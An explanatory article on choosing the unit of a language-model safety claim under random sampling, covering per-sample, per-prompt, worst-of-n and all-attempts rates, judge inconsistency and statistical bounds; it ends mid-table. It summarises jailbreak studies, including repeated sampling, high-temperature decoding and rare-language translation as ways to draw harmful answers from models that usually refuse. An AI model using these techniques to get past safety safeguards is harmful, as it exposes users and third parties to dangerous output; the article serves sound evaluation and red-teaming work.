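# Choosing the unit of a safety claim when model outputs are random

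## Why one model has several failure rates

A safety claim about a language model is a statement about how often the model produces harmful output, usually given as a percentage, and a percentage needs a denominator. The choice of denominator is unusually open for language models because they generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal the first time and a harmful answer the second. A tester might report the share of answers that are harmful, the share of questions that carry a real risk of a harmful answer, or the share of questions that produce one within a hundred tries. Two of these percentages can differ more than sixtyfold for the same model. A company might care more about how many harmful answers all its users will receive in a year.

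### How a model draws its output

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In Claude, the model family of the company Anthropic, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, write the probability of token $i$, with score $z_i$, as

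$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the person running the model can often choose. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text as input. Because every drawn token becomes part of the input for the next, one early draw can settle whether the output turns into a refusal or an answer.

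Temperature changes how much room the less likely tokens get. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-service system with four possible next steps, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask a question | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

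Suppose denying the request is the harmful outcome. It happens about once in 1,000 runs at temperature 0.5, once in 53 at temperature 1 and once in 13 at temperature 2, although the model's scores are the same at all three temperatures. The failure rate therefore depends on the settings as well as the model.

The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting value called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that anyone who fixes the seed, the model, the input and the numerical environment will get the same text every time. A developer can use this to replay an incident, but it does little to support a safety claim, because ordinary users neither choose nor know the seed and so in effect get a fresh draw each time.

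### Why temperature 0 does not settle the matter

As the temperature falls towards zero, the highest-scoring token gets nearly all the probability. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software usually just picks the top token every time, which is called greedy decoding. In principle this gives each prompt one output and makes the question of rates much simpler, but the same prompt can still return different texts in practice.

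Part of the reason lies in computer arithmetic. A computer stores numbers with a limited count of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay by Horace He of that AI company, gives an extreme case: adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> leaves 0, while doing the subtraction first leaves 0.1. (LLM stands for large language model, and inference means running one.)

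Rounding alone would produce the same small error each time. When He repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results matched to the last bit. Results vary because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so the scores for one user's prompt shift very slightly with other users' traffic. If two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score, a difference in the last digit is enough to swap them, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also explains, and the rest of the text can then differ.

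Thinking Machines measured the effect by prompting Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model returned 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 giving it as "New York City". If the second wording had been harmful, this prompt would have had a failure rate of 0.8% at a setting that many people take to be deterministic. With new arithmetic routines that kept the order of additions from depending on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the new routines took 42 seconds to do a job that had taken 26.

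Differences of this kind also affect benchmark scores. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* covers five commercially hosted models on eight tasks, with ten runs each at settings that should have removed all randomness. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs.

Some users can no longer change the temperature. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) state that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 return an error if a developer sets it to anything other than the default. The *Method* page on temperature in Anthropic's developer documentation gives that default as 1.0 and adds that even at 0.0 the results "will not be fully deterministic". Testers and customers of these models therefore both work with randomly sampled outputs.

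Systems that take actions as well as write text have more sources of variation. A model that searches the web or queries a database may find a changed page or a new record on its second run, and fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this. Hydari and Iqbal add that a difference of a few tokens, trivial in a chat reply, can lead to a different database query or a mistaken refund.

### What to count as a failure

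Suppose a developer decides that its model must not reproduce copyrighted song lyrics. A *request* is what somebody asks for, however they word it, such as the lyrics of a particular song. People can word one request as many different *prompts*. One prompt might just ask for the lyrics, while another might explain that the writer has to sing the song at a wedding and needs every verse. A *sample* is one output drawn from the model for one input. An *attempt* at a request is one prompt sent and one output received. Ten samples for the wedding prompt show how the model handles that wording, whereas ten attempts at the request may use ten wordings.

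A *failure* is an output that meets the stated definition of harm, which here might be "contains at least one full verse, word for word". An attacker is anyone trying to get the forbidden output, so a failure of the model is a success for the attacker. The *judge* is the person or classifier that decides whether an output is a failure.

The choice of judge can change a model's measured failure rate. An output that quotes a song's chorus and summarises its verses is a failure under some definitions and harmless under others. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four small models on 876 harmful prompts and handled such cases by giving the judge three labels: refusal, partial answer with caveats, and compliance. Its two judges, both language models, agreed on 89.1% of the 35,005 outputs that both labelled.

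One of the judges was also inconsistent. Larsen selected 154 prompts to which the model Qwen 2.5 7B had returned exactly the same text five times. For 9 of them, the judge, which also ran with random sampling, gave the identical texts different labels. A measured failure rate can therefore change even when the model's outputs do not, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the definition of failure and the judge that applied it.

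The central quantity is the *elicitation probability* $p$, the probability that one fixed prompt produces a failure when sampled once. It need not be close to 0 or 1. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), a prompt that had once drawn a harmful answer did so again only about 20% of the time.

### Four units for the same behaviour

The per-sample rate is the probability that a single output is a failure when the input is drawn from a stated population. A per-prompt claim gives the share of prompts whose probability of eliciting a failure exceeds a stated threshold. The worst-of-n rate, which attackers call best-of-n, is the share of requests for which at least one of $n$ attempts yields a failure. A deployment exposure claim covers all the inputs a deployed system will process over a stated period, and gives either the expected number of failures or the probability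 of at least one.

The step from one attempt to many takes a line of algebra. Send a prompt with elicitation probability $p$ to the model $n$ times, each time in a new conversation. A single attempt passes without a failure with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no influence on the next, the probabilities multiply, and all $n$ attempts pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The probability of at least one failure is whatever remains:

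$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p$ = 1%, this gives a 1% chance of at least one failure in one attempt, 9.6% in 10 attempts and 63% in 100. Up to about ten attempts, multiplying $p$ by the number of attempts comes close (ten times 1% is 10%). At 100 attempts, multiplication gives 100%, which is too high. The average number of failures is exactly one, but about 26% of such series contain two or more failures and 37% contain none.

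The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. They are not if they follow one another in a single conversation, where an earlier refusal becomes part of the input, or if the server stores its first answer and sends it again. Changing the wording between attempts gives each prompt its own elicitation probability, so the chance of no failures becomes the product of $1-p_1$, $1-p_2$ and so on.

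### Two models with the same average

Suppose a test set has 100 prompts, each with a different request. Model A fails 1% of the time on each prompt. Model B always fails on one prompt and never fails on the other 99.

| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Per-sample rate | 1% | 1% |
| Expected failures in 1,000 random queries | 10 | 10 |
| Share of prompts with $p$ above 0.5% | 100% | 1% |
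| Share of prompts with $p$ above 50% | 0% | 1% |
| Worst-of-10 rate | 9.6% | 1% |
| Worst-of-100 rate | 63% | 1% |

Models A and B share more than the averages in the first two rows. If each of the 1,000 queries uses a prompt picked at random from the 100, every query has a 1% chance of failing on either model. The number of failures then follows the same distribution for both models, with an average of ten and usually somewhere between 4 and 16. A tester who counts only failures cannot tell A from B, however many queries they run. To tell them apart, the tester has to note which prompt failed and send it again. Model B will fail on it every time, while Model A will fail about once in 100 tries.

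In the per-prompt rows, which model looks worse depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5%, Model A counts as failing on every prompt and Model B on only one. At 50%, Model A doesn't count as failing on any prompt.

Models A and B differ in *heterogeneity*, the spread of elicitation probabilities across prompts or requests. Model A has none and Model B has as much as an average of 1% allows, so they set the limits of the worst-of-n rate. Any model with a per-sample rate of 1% on these prompts must have a worst-of-100 rate between 1% (Model B) and 63% (Model A). The curve $1-(1-p)^n$ rises steeply while $p$ is small and then flattens, so concentrating the same total failure probability on fewer prompts lowers the share of prompts that fail within $n$ attempts. Real models have some spread. In Larsen's data, most prompts drew the same label every time, while a minority changed label as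 the seed and temperature changed.

Both models therefore have a per-sample rate of 1%, even though a user who tries each of the 100 prompts 100 times will get a harmful answer to about 63 of them with one model and to only one with the other.

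## Writing the claim so that its unit is explicit

If the 99% in "the model refuses 99% of harmful requests" refers to single outputs, the sentence is true of both Model A, whose failures are spread evenly over all prompts, and Model B, whose failures all come from one prompt. If it refers to prompts that yield nothing harmful in 100 attempts, the sentence is true only of Model B. The writer can remove this ambiguity by stating seven things.

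| Part of the claim | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The event that counts, and the judge that decides | The output contains a full verse of a song, according to a text-matching program |
| Inputs | The population of prompts, and how the tester drew from it | 10,000 prompts drawn at random from October's requests for lyrics |
| System | Model version, instructions, temperature, filters | Version 3 with its default settings |
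| Attempts | How many per request, and whether the wording may change | One |
| Combining rule | How the results become a single figure | Average over all outputs |
| Period | The dates or amount of use that the claim covers | November, with no change to the system |
| Bound | An upper limit and its confidence level | Below 1.2%, with 95% confidence |

A tester who saw 100 failures in the 10,000 outputs could claim the bound in the example. The period matters even for a claim about single outputs, because users change what they ask and developers change the system. A tester who bases a claim about November on October's prompts also assumes that the two months are alike.

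The definition of failure can change the figure more than anything else in the table. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreaks, methods for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, on three small open models. One jailbreak translates the request into a language that is rare in training data. It succeeded on 96.0% of requests when success meant that the answer contained no stock refusal phrase, but on 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answer was. Of 50 answers from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English. "Refuses" is therefore a poor word for a safety claim, since a model can fail to refuse and still do no harm.

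The attacker's settings also affect the success rate. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one automated attack on the open model Mistral 7B in nine configurations. The best configuration succeeded on 69% of 100 requests, the average across configurations was 39.7%, and at least one configuration succeeded on 88% of the requests. A paper could report any of these three numbers as the attack's success rate on that model.

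The scope of a claim depends on the population of inputs it covers. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, distinguish a claim about a fixed benchmark from a claim about the wider population its tasks represent. More attempts on the same tasks can make the first claim as precise as desired, but not the second, because tasks outside the benchmark remain untested. More attempts also cannot correct an unrepresentative selection of tasks.

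Published work often leaves several of the seven parts blank. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which covers models that carry out tasks, criticizes many papers for reporting only the success rate for a single attempt, often from one run, and for seldom giving the number of runs.

### Five readings of one sentence

Someone who says that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests might mean any of these five claims, each checked against the two models.

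| Reading | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of outputs are failures | True | True |
| At least 99% of prompts have an elicitation probability below 0.5% | False (none do) | True |
| At least 99% of prompts produce no failure in 100 attempts | False (about 37%) | True |
| Fewer than 0.1% of prompts fail ten times out of ten | True | False (1%) |
| Someone who sends all 100 prompts once has a 99% chance of seeing no failure | False (37%) | False (0%) |

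Model B looks safer in the second and third rows and worse in the last two. The difference matters in practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft testing guidance from the US standards agency, argues that developers can make a targeted fix when an AI agent fails on a fixed set of tasks, but not when it fails on different tasks in each run. Model B's developer can bring the measured rate to zero by blocking one prompt, but no single block would do this for Model A.

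### The combining rules as formulas

Here $p$ is a prompt's elicitation probability and $E[\cdot]$ is the average over the prompts in the stated population. Each combining rule turns the same collection of $p$'s into a different number, and a third model, Model C, helps to show by how much. Model C also fails on 1% of outputs, but it never fails on 90 of its 100 prompts, fails 5% of the time on nine, and fails 55% of the time on one.

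| Rule | Formula | Model C | If every $p$ were 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over outputs | $E[p]$ | 1% | 1% |
| Share of prompts above a threshold $t$ (here 0.5%) | $P(p>t)$ | 10% | 100% |
| Any of $n$ attempts fails (here 10) | $E[1-(1-p)^n]$ | 4.6% | 9.6% |
| All of $n$ attempts fail (here 2) | $E[p^n]$ | 0.325% | 0.01% |
| At least one failure in a deployment (here each prompt once) | $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$ | 72% | 63% |

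The last column puts the average into the formula for a single prompt, which gives the wrong result for Model C in every row below the first. For repeated attempts, the direction of the error is predictable because spread among the prompts raises the all-attempts rate and lowers the any-attempt rate, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) also finds for repeated runs of AI agents. The any-attempt curve flattens as $p$ grows, which is why Model B had the lower worst-of-100 rate. The all-attempts curve, $p^n$, steepens, so one prompt with a high $p$ can raise the average rate more than several prompts with a low $p$ reduce it.

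Anyone who knows the whole distribution of $p$ can work out all five numbers, as long as the attempts are independent and the deployment's inputs are known or follow the same distribution. The mean alone gives much less, though multiplying it by the number of inputs gives the expected number of failures, however widely $p$ varies. The mean also gives the probability of at least one failure, but only when every input is a fresh random draw from the population. If the list of prompts is fixed, or users return to the same prompt, that probability depends on the individual values of $p$.

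For the remaining rules the mean only sets limits:

- The any-attempt rate lies between $E[p]$ and $1-(1-E[p])^n$.
- The all-attempts rate lies between $E[p]^n$ and $E[p]$.
- The share of prompts above a threshold $t$ is at most $E[p]/t$. With a mean of 1%, no more than 2% of prompts can have a $p$ above 50%.

A per-prompt claim at a single threshold does not pin down the other rates either. If a tester knows only that 10% of Model C's prompts lie above 0.5%, its worst-of-100 rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 45%. (It is 9.9%.)

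Sending each prompt twice is enough to estimate how much $p$ varies across prompts. The share of prompts that fail both times estimates $E[p^2]$, and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance of $p$. For Model C this is 0.325% minus 0.01%, or a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. The standard deviation is zero for Model A and about 10 points for Model B. A tester who uses a budget of 2,000 outputs to send 2,000 prompts once each cannot make this calculation.

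### A comparison of 392 outputs with one

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when a published comparison mixes two of these rules. Its main case is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. The attack varies the decoding settings, such as the temperature, and leaves the prompt unchanged. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, the study reported a success rate of 0.89 for this attack and 0.31 for GCG, an established attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt.

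For each request, Generation Exploitation drew eight outputs under each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising output and the judge evaluated only that one, so the reported 0.89 is close to a worst-of-392 rate. GCG refined its string over 500 steps and then drew a single output. A prompt with a $p$ of 1% has a 98% chance of producing at least one failure in 392 attempts, so a weak attack could score very well under Generation Exploitation's procedure. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given GCG 392 tries, using strings from 392 of its 500 steps.

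They then measured how much of the advantage came from the counting. They drew 49 outputs for each of 100 harmful prompts at each of the 49 settings, and added two higher temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0. On the 13B model the one-shot rate, the share of single outputs that the judge counted as harmful, stayed near 0.2 at almost every setting and moved only at the highest temperatures. The worst-of-49 rate rose with temperature. (On the smaller 7B model the one-shot rate rose more clearly as well.)

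The estimates for individual prompts explain how both can be true. As the temperature rose, many prompts failed less often, while others that had almost never failed began to fail occasionally. These changes cancelled out in the average but not in the worst-of-49 rate. When a prompt's failure rate rises from 0 to 5%, its chance of failing at least once in 49 attempts rises from 0 to 92%, whereas a prompt whose rate drops from 90% to 50% is still almost certain to fail at least once. So the claim "A higher temperature makes this model less safe" is roughly false for one output and true for 49.

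Their third case is a survey of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues, which gave each method about 50 tries per request but gave the unmodified request only one. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 tries as well, on Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 2.0, and these scored 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on that model, and most had scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little, but repeating the unmodified request 50 times belongs in any such comparison as a baseline.

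A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high, but Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at 0.8, the default of the software they used. With one output per request, Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers to 50 unmodified requests. With 100 outputs per request, their language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand found about 42%. Some of the rise may come from judge errors, which accumulate as the number of outputs grows. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these rates should not be assumed to hold for current models, but the arithmetic that separates the two rates applies to any model that samples its output.

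### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues turn these cases into a general criterion. An *estimand* is the true quantity in a population that a measured rate is supposed to estimate. To define one for a jailbreak test, the tester must specify which outputs count as a success, which distribution the harmful requests come from, what knowledge and resources the attacker has, and how the results of several attempts are combined. In the template above, the first six parts define the estimand and the seventh gives the precision of the estimate.

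Two measured rates support a conclusion about which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the two quantities being estimated would itself bear on that conclusion. The paper gives the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. That comparison is meaningless however many patients enrol, and so is comparing a worst-of-392 rate with a one-shot rate.

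The second condition, measurement validity, requires each rate to track its estimand. The 160 prompts in Chu and colleagues' survey include requests such as tips for using adult dating apps, and only one of the ten prompts in its political activities category would clearly break the usage policy that the category was based on. A high success rate on these prompts is weak evidence of danger. Judges can also err differently on different models. In a worked example from the paper, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge labels 80% of each model's outputs correctly, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on one model and mostly misses on the other.

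Matching the number of attempts helps meet the first condition but doesn't guarantee it. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the open model Vicuna. One used a fixed fictional scenario and got one answer per request, while the other reworded the request repeatedly and got up to 25. The rewording attack led by 64% to 32%. When both could collect at most five answers, the scenario attack led by 66% to 16%. But the change also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so we can't attribute the reversal to the number of answers alone. A claim about an attack that learns from earlier attempts needs to describe both the number of attempts and how they are organised.

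### Counting only attacks that work every time

The worst-of-$n$ rule counts an attack on a request as successful if any of the $n$ attempts works. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) of Qualcomm propose the opposite rule in *The Great Pretender*. They observe that a jailbreak prompt from a method with a high published success rate may work only five times out of ten when reused. Their rule, Consistency for Attack Success, counts a prompt only if all $k$ repetitions end in a harmful verdict. For independent attempts the expected rate is $E[p^k]$, which falls towards the share of prompts that produce a harmful verdict every time as $k$ grows.

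The paper tested four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points, and for one attack it fell from 96% to 80%. The decline disappeared when the judge ran at temperature 0, and the paper attributes all of it to randomness in the judge. The experiment repeated only the verdicts, so the drop measures the judge's inconsistency rather than how often the models would produce harm again. The paper's conclusion that the usual figures are inflated is therefore broader than its results suggest. The precision of the results is hard to assess because the paper describes its test set as ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

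In a second experiment, the repetition took place during the attack's search for prompts. The attack kept a prompt only if it drew a set number of harmful verdicts in a row, each with a new random seed. When that number was raised from one to ten, the share of prompts that later passed ten verdicts rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. Two papers that use the same attack with different search rules will therefore report different rates.

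Requiring a judge to flag an output every time removes false alarms, but it also removes real failures that the judge misses even once. The paper gives this drawback little weight. A judge that recognises a particular harmful output 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time.

The all-attempts rule is older than its use for jailbreaks. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced it under the name pass^k, because a company wants an agent that handles the same case correctly every time. The counterpart that asks for at least one success, pass@k, suits programming tasks in which a test can pick out the one solution that works. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, the unbiased estimate of its chance of succeeding in all of $k$ runs is

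$$\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

With six successes in ten runs and $k=3$, this gives 20/120, or 17%. Cubing the observed rate of 60% would give 22%. Cubing the observed rate gives too high an estimate on average, for the same reason that spread raises $E[p^n]$.

For safety, counting a prompt as a failure only when all $n$ attempts fail is right when harm depends on repetition. Someone who wants to publish a jailbreak prompt for thousands of people to copy, or build it into an automated process, needs it to work nearly every time. The rule also suits a developer deciding which failures to reproduce and repair first. It is wrong when one harmful output is enough, as with dangerous instructions that a person can save and reuse. With a $p$ of 50%, a prompt fails at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time but fails all ten only 0.1% of the time, so a safety claim based on the all-ten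 rate would hide almost all of the risk. A developer who wants to claim that the model *behaves well* on every attempt also needs the worst-of-$n$ rate, which is the chance that at least one attempt fails, because one minus that rate is the chance that all $n$ attempts are safe.

### Which question each unit answers

| Question | Unit | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is one output to be harmful? | Per-sample rate | $E[p]$ |
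| How many harmful outputs will $N$ uses produce on average? | Expected count | $N \cdot E[p]$ |
| How many of the prompts carry more than a given risk? | Per-prompt claim | $P(p>t)$ |
| Can somebody who tries $n$ times get a harmful output? | Worst-of-$n$ rate | $E[1-(1-p)^n]$ |
| Will a prompt that works once work every time? | All-attempts rate | $E[p^n]$ |
| Will anything go wrong at all during the period? | At-least-once probability | $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$ |

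## Measuring the rate per sample and per prompt

Chance enters a measured failure rate twice, once in the choice of test prompts and again in the outputs that the model happens to draw. The usual design samples at both levels:

1. Draw $K$ prompts at random from the stated population.
2. Send each prompt $m$ times, each time in a new conversation, with the temperature, instructions and filters that users will get.
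3. For each prompt, divide the number of failures by $m$ to estimate its elicitation probability $p$.
4. Average the $K$ estimates to get the per-sample rate.

### How precise the average is

The estimate for a randomly drawn prompt varies for two reasons. Prompts differ in their true $p$, which contributes $\mathrm{Var}(p)$. And a single output either fails or doesn't, which has a variance of $p(1-p)$ for a given prompt, or $p(1-p)/m$ after averaging $m$ independent outputs. The two variances add up, and averaging over $K$ independent prompts divides the total by $K$:

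$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{K} + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{Km}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same formula for benchmark scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first term data noise and the second prediction noise.

More prompts shrink both terms, while more samples per prompt shrink only the second. If the total number of outputs, $Km$, is fixed, so is the second term, and the only way to estimate the mean more precisely is to spread the outputs over more prompts. The table shows the standard error (the square root of the variance) for four ways to divide 3,000 outputs among prompts. It assumes three large populations of prompts with the same mixes of $p$ as Models A, B and C, which all fail on 1% of outputs.

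| Design | Model A | Model B | Model C | Chance of catching a prompt with $p$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 prompts, once each | 0.18 points | 0.18 points | 0.18 points | 1% |
| 1,500 prompts, twice each | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 2% |
| 300 prompts, 10 times each | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 10% |
| 30 prompts, 100 times each | 0.18 | 1.82 | 1.04 | 63% |

The last column shows why it helps to repeat prompts. A prompt that fails 1% of the time will almost certainly look safe if the tester sends it once, but will probably fail at least once in 100 samples. The second row is a good compromise for many purposes, because two samples per prompt are enough to estimate the spread of $p$ and reduce precision only slightly.

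Miller warns against computing the error bar as if all $Km$ outputs were independent. The tester should divide the standard deviation of the $K$ per-prompt estimates by $\sqrt{K}$, which covers both terms. Related prompts need a further correction. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions. Safety benchmarks with many prompts built from one template have the same problem.

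Repeated samples improve precision more in two cases. If the claim covers only a fixed list of prompts and the tester uses them all, the first term disappears. The first term also shrinks when a tester compares two models on the same prompts, because prompts that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, a tester who ignores the pairing and uses one answer per problem can detect only gaps of about 11 percentage points or more. Pairing the problems and averaging many answers to each lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

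### What zero failures prove

Suppose a test produces no failures in $N$ independent samples. A model with a per-sample rate of $r$ gets through such a test with probability $(1-r)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With 3,000 clean samples the bound is 0.1%, so the result is compatible with 1,000 failures per million queries. The tester would need three million clean samples to lower the bound to one in a million.

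*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between the two ends and raises the bound for zero failures from about 3/$N$ to about 3.7/$N$. A single failure raises the one-sided bound to about 4.7/$N$. If the judge recognises only 80% of failures, the tester has to divide the bound by 0.8, which raises a bound of 0.1% to 0.125%.

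*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how likely an unsafe model is to pass a test by chance. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of completing 520 independent trials without a failure, and a model with a rate of 0.01% has a 95% chance. To keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, an evaluation needs 299 trials for a failure rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

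Kaur partly defends benchmarks, since a clean result is strong evidence about common failures. By Kaur's formula, 520 clean trials are about 14 times as likely from a model that fails 0.5% of the time as from one that fails 1%. But they are only 1.3 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, so they barely help to distinguish those two rates.

### Why 300 prompts sampled ten times are not 3,000 tests

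If a tester sends 300 prompts ten times each and sees no failures, the per-sample failure rate could still be nearly 1%, well above the 0.1% bound that 3,000 independent clean outputs would support. Suppose 1% of the population's prompts always fail and the rest never do, as with Model B. The test will see no failures if it includes none of the bad prompts, which has a probability of $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. Sampling each prompt nine more times doesn't change that probability. A per-sample rate of nearly 1% would mean almost 10,000 failures in a million queries.

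The chance that a prompt passes all $m$ samples is the average of $(1-p)^m$ over prompts. For a given mean $p$, this average is highest when every $p$ is either 0 or 1. A bound of $3/K$ covers this worst case, so it holds whatever the spread of $p$. The bound of $3/(Km)$ holds only if every prompt has the same $p$. For 300 prompts sampled ten times each, the two bounds are 1% and 0.1%.

Statisticians describe the cases in between with the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two outputs for the same prompt. It equals $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ divided by $E[p](1-E[p])$, which is 0 for Model A, 1 for Model B and 0.32 for Model C. Dividing 3,000 by the design effect gives the number of independent samples that would estimate the mean equally well, which is 3,000 for Model A, 300 for Model B and about 780 for Model C. Kaur adds that this number is an approximation and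 shouldn't go into the exact formula for a confidence bound. If a test finds no failures, the tester can't estimate $\rho$ from its data. Unless the tester knows $\rho$ from elsewhere, the defensible bound is $3/K$.

The repeated samples do support a per-prompt claim. A prompt with a $p$ above a threshold $t$ fails at least once in $m$ samples with a probability of at least $1-(1-t)^m$. After a clean test, the 95% bound on the share of such prompts is about

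$$\frac{3}{K\,[1-(1-t)^m]}$$

For 300 prompts sampled ten times each, at most 1.5% of prompts can have a $p$ above 10%, but as many as 10% could have a $p$ above 1%. With 100 samples per prompt, the share that could have a $p$ above 1% falls to 1.6%.

Kaur gives an example of a published result that mixes the two levels. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal, which is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The testers had drawn five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, which could be anywhere from 4 to 20, so the per-sample rate in the test could have been anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

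### How often a prompt changes its verdict

In a study that first appeared in December 2025, Larsen measured how much of this variation a tester would meet in practice with four small models. The table gives the share of the 876 harmful prompts whose outputs under five random seeds were not all labeled the same (refusal, partial answer or compliance).

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
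|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Part of this variation comes from the judge, which sometimes labels identical texts differently. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 produced five identical texts for 154 prompts, and 9 of those prompts still changed label, out of 81 that changed label overall. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it could by itself produce about 50 mixed verdicts. The judge was far more consistent on Llama's outputs, giving mixed labels to 1 prompt out of 643.

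These percentages are also not failure rates, since many of the changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. With all temperatures pooled, 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once, but only 11.4% did when partial answers were counted as refusals. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of outputs, which Larsen suggests may reflect less coherent text.

Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, because the majority label from three samples matched the majority label from all 20 runs for 95% of prompts. This rule is sensible for finding a prompt's typical verdict but wrong for finding rare failures. If a prompt fails in 2 of 20 runs, its majority label is "refusal", and the majority label from three samples will usually be "refusal" too.

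Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, also settle on about three outputs per prompt. They drew one to five outputs per prompt from four small models, using requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, and counted a prompt as a failure if any output was harmful. The measured rate rose with the number of outputs, and most of the increase came early. They conclude that moderate sampling reveals most of the harmful behaviour that can be observed in practice.

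The data cannot support that conclusion for rare failures. A prompt with a $p$ of one in 1,000 has only a 0.5% chance of failing within five samples, so the curve would look flat after three samples even if many such prompts existed. The counts were also small, and the labels came from simple rules. On Gemma, one of the better-aligned models, the analysis at three samples rests on four harmful outputs.

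Much larger samples reveal behavior that doesn't appear in five outputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five open models, 10,000 times each at temperature 1.0. They also drew one output per request with greedy decoding.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with any harmful output in 10,000 |
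|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
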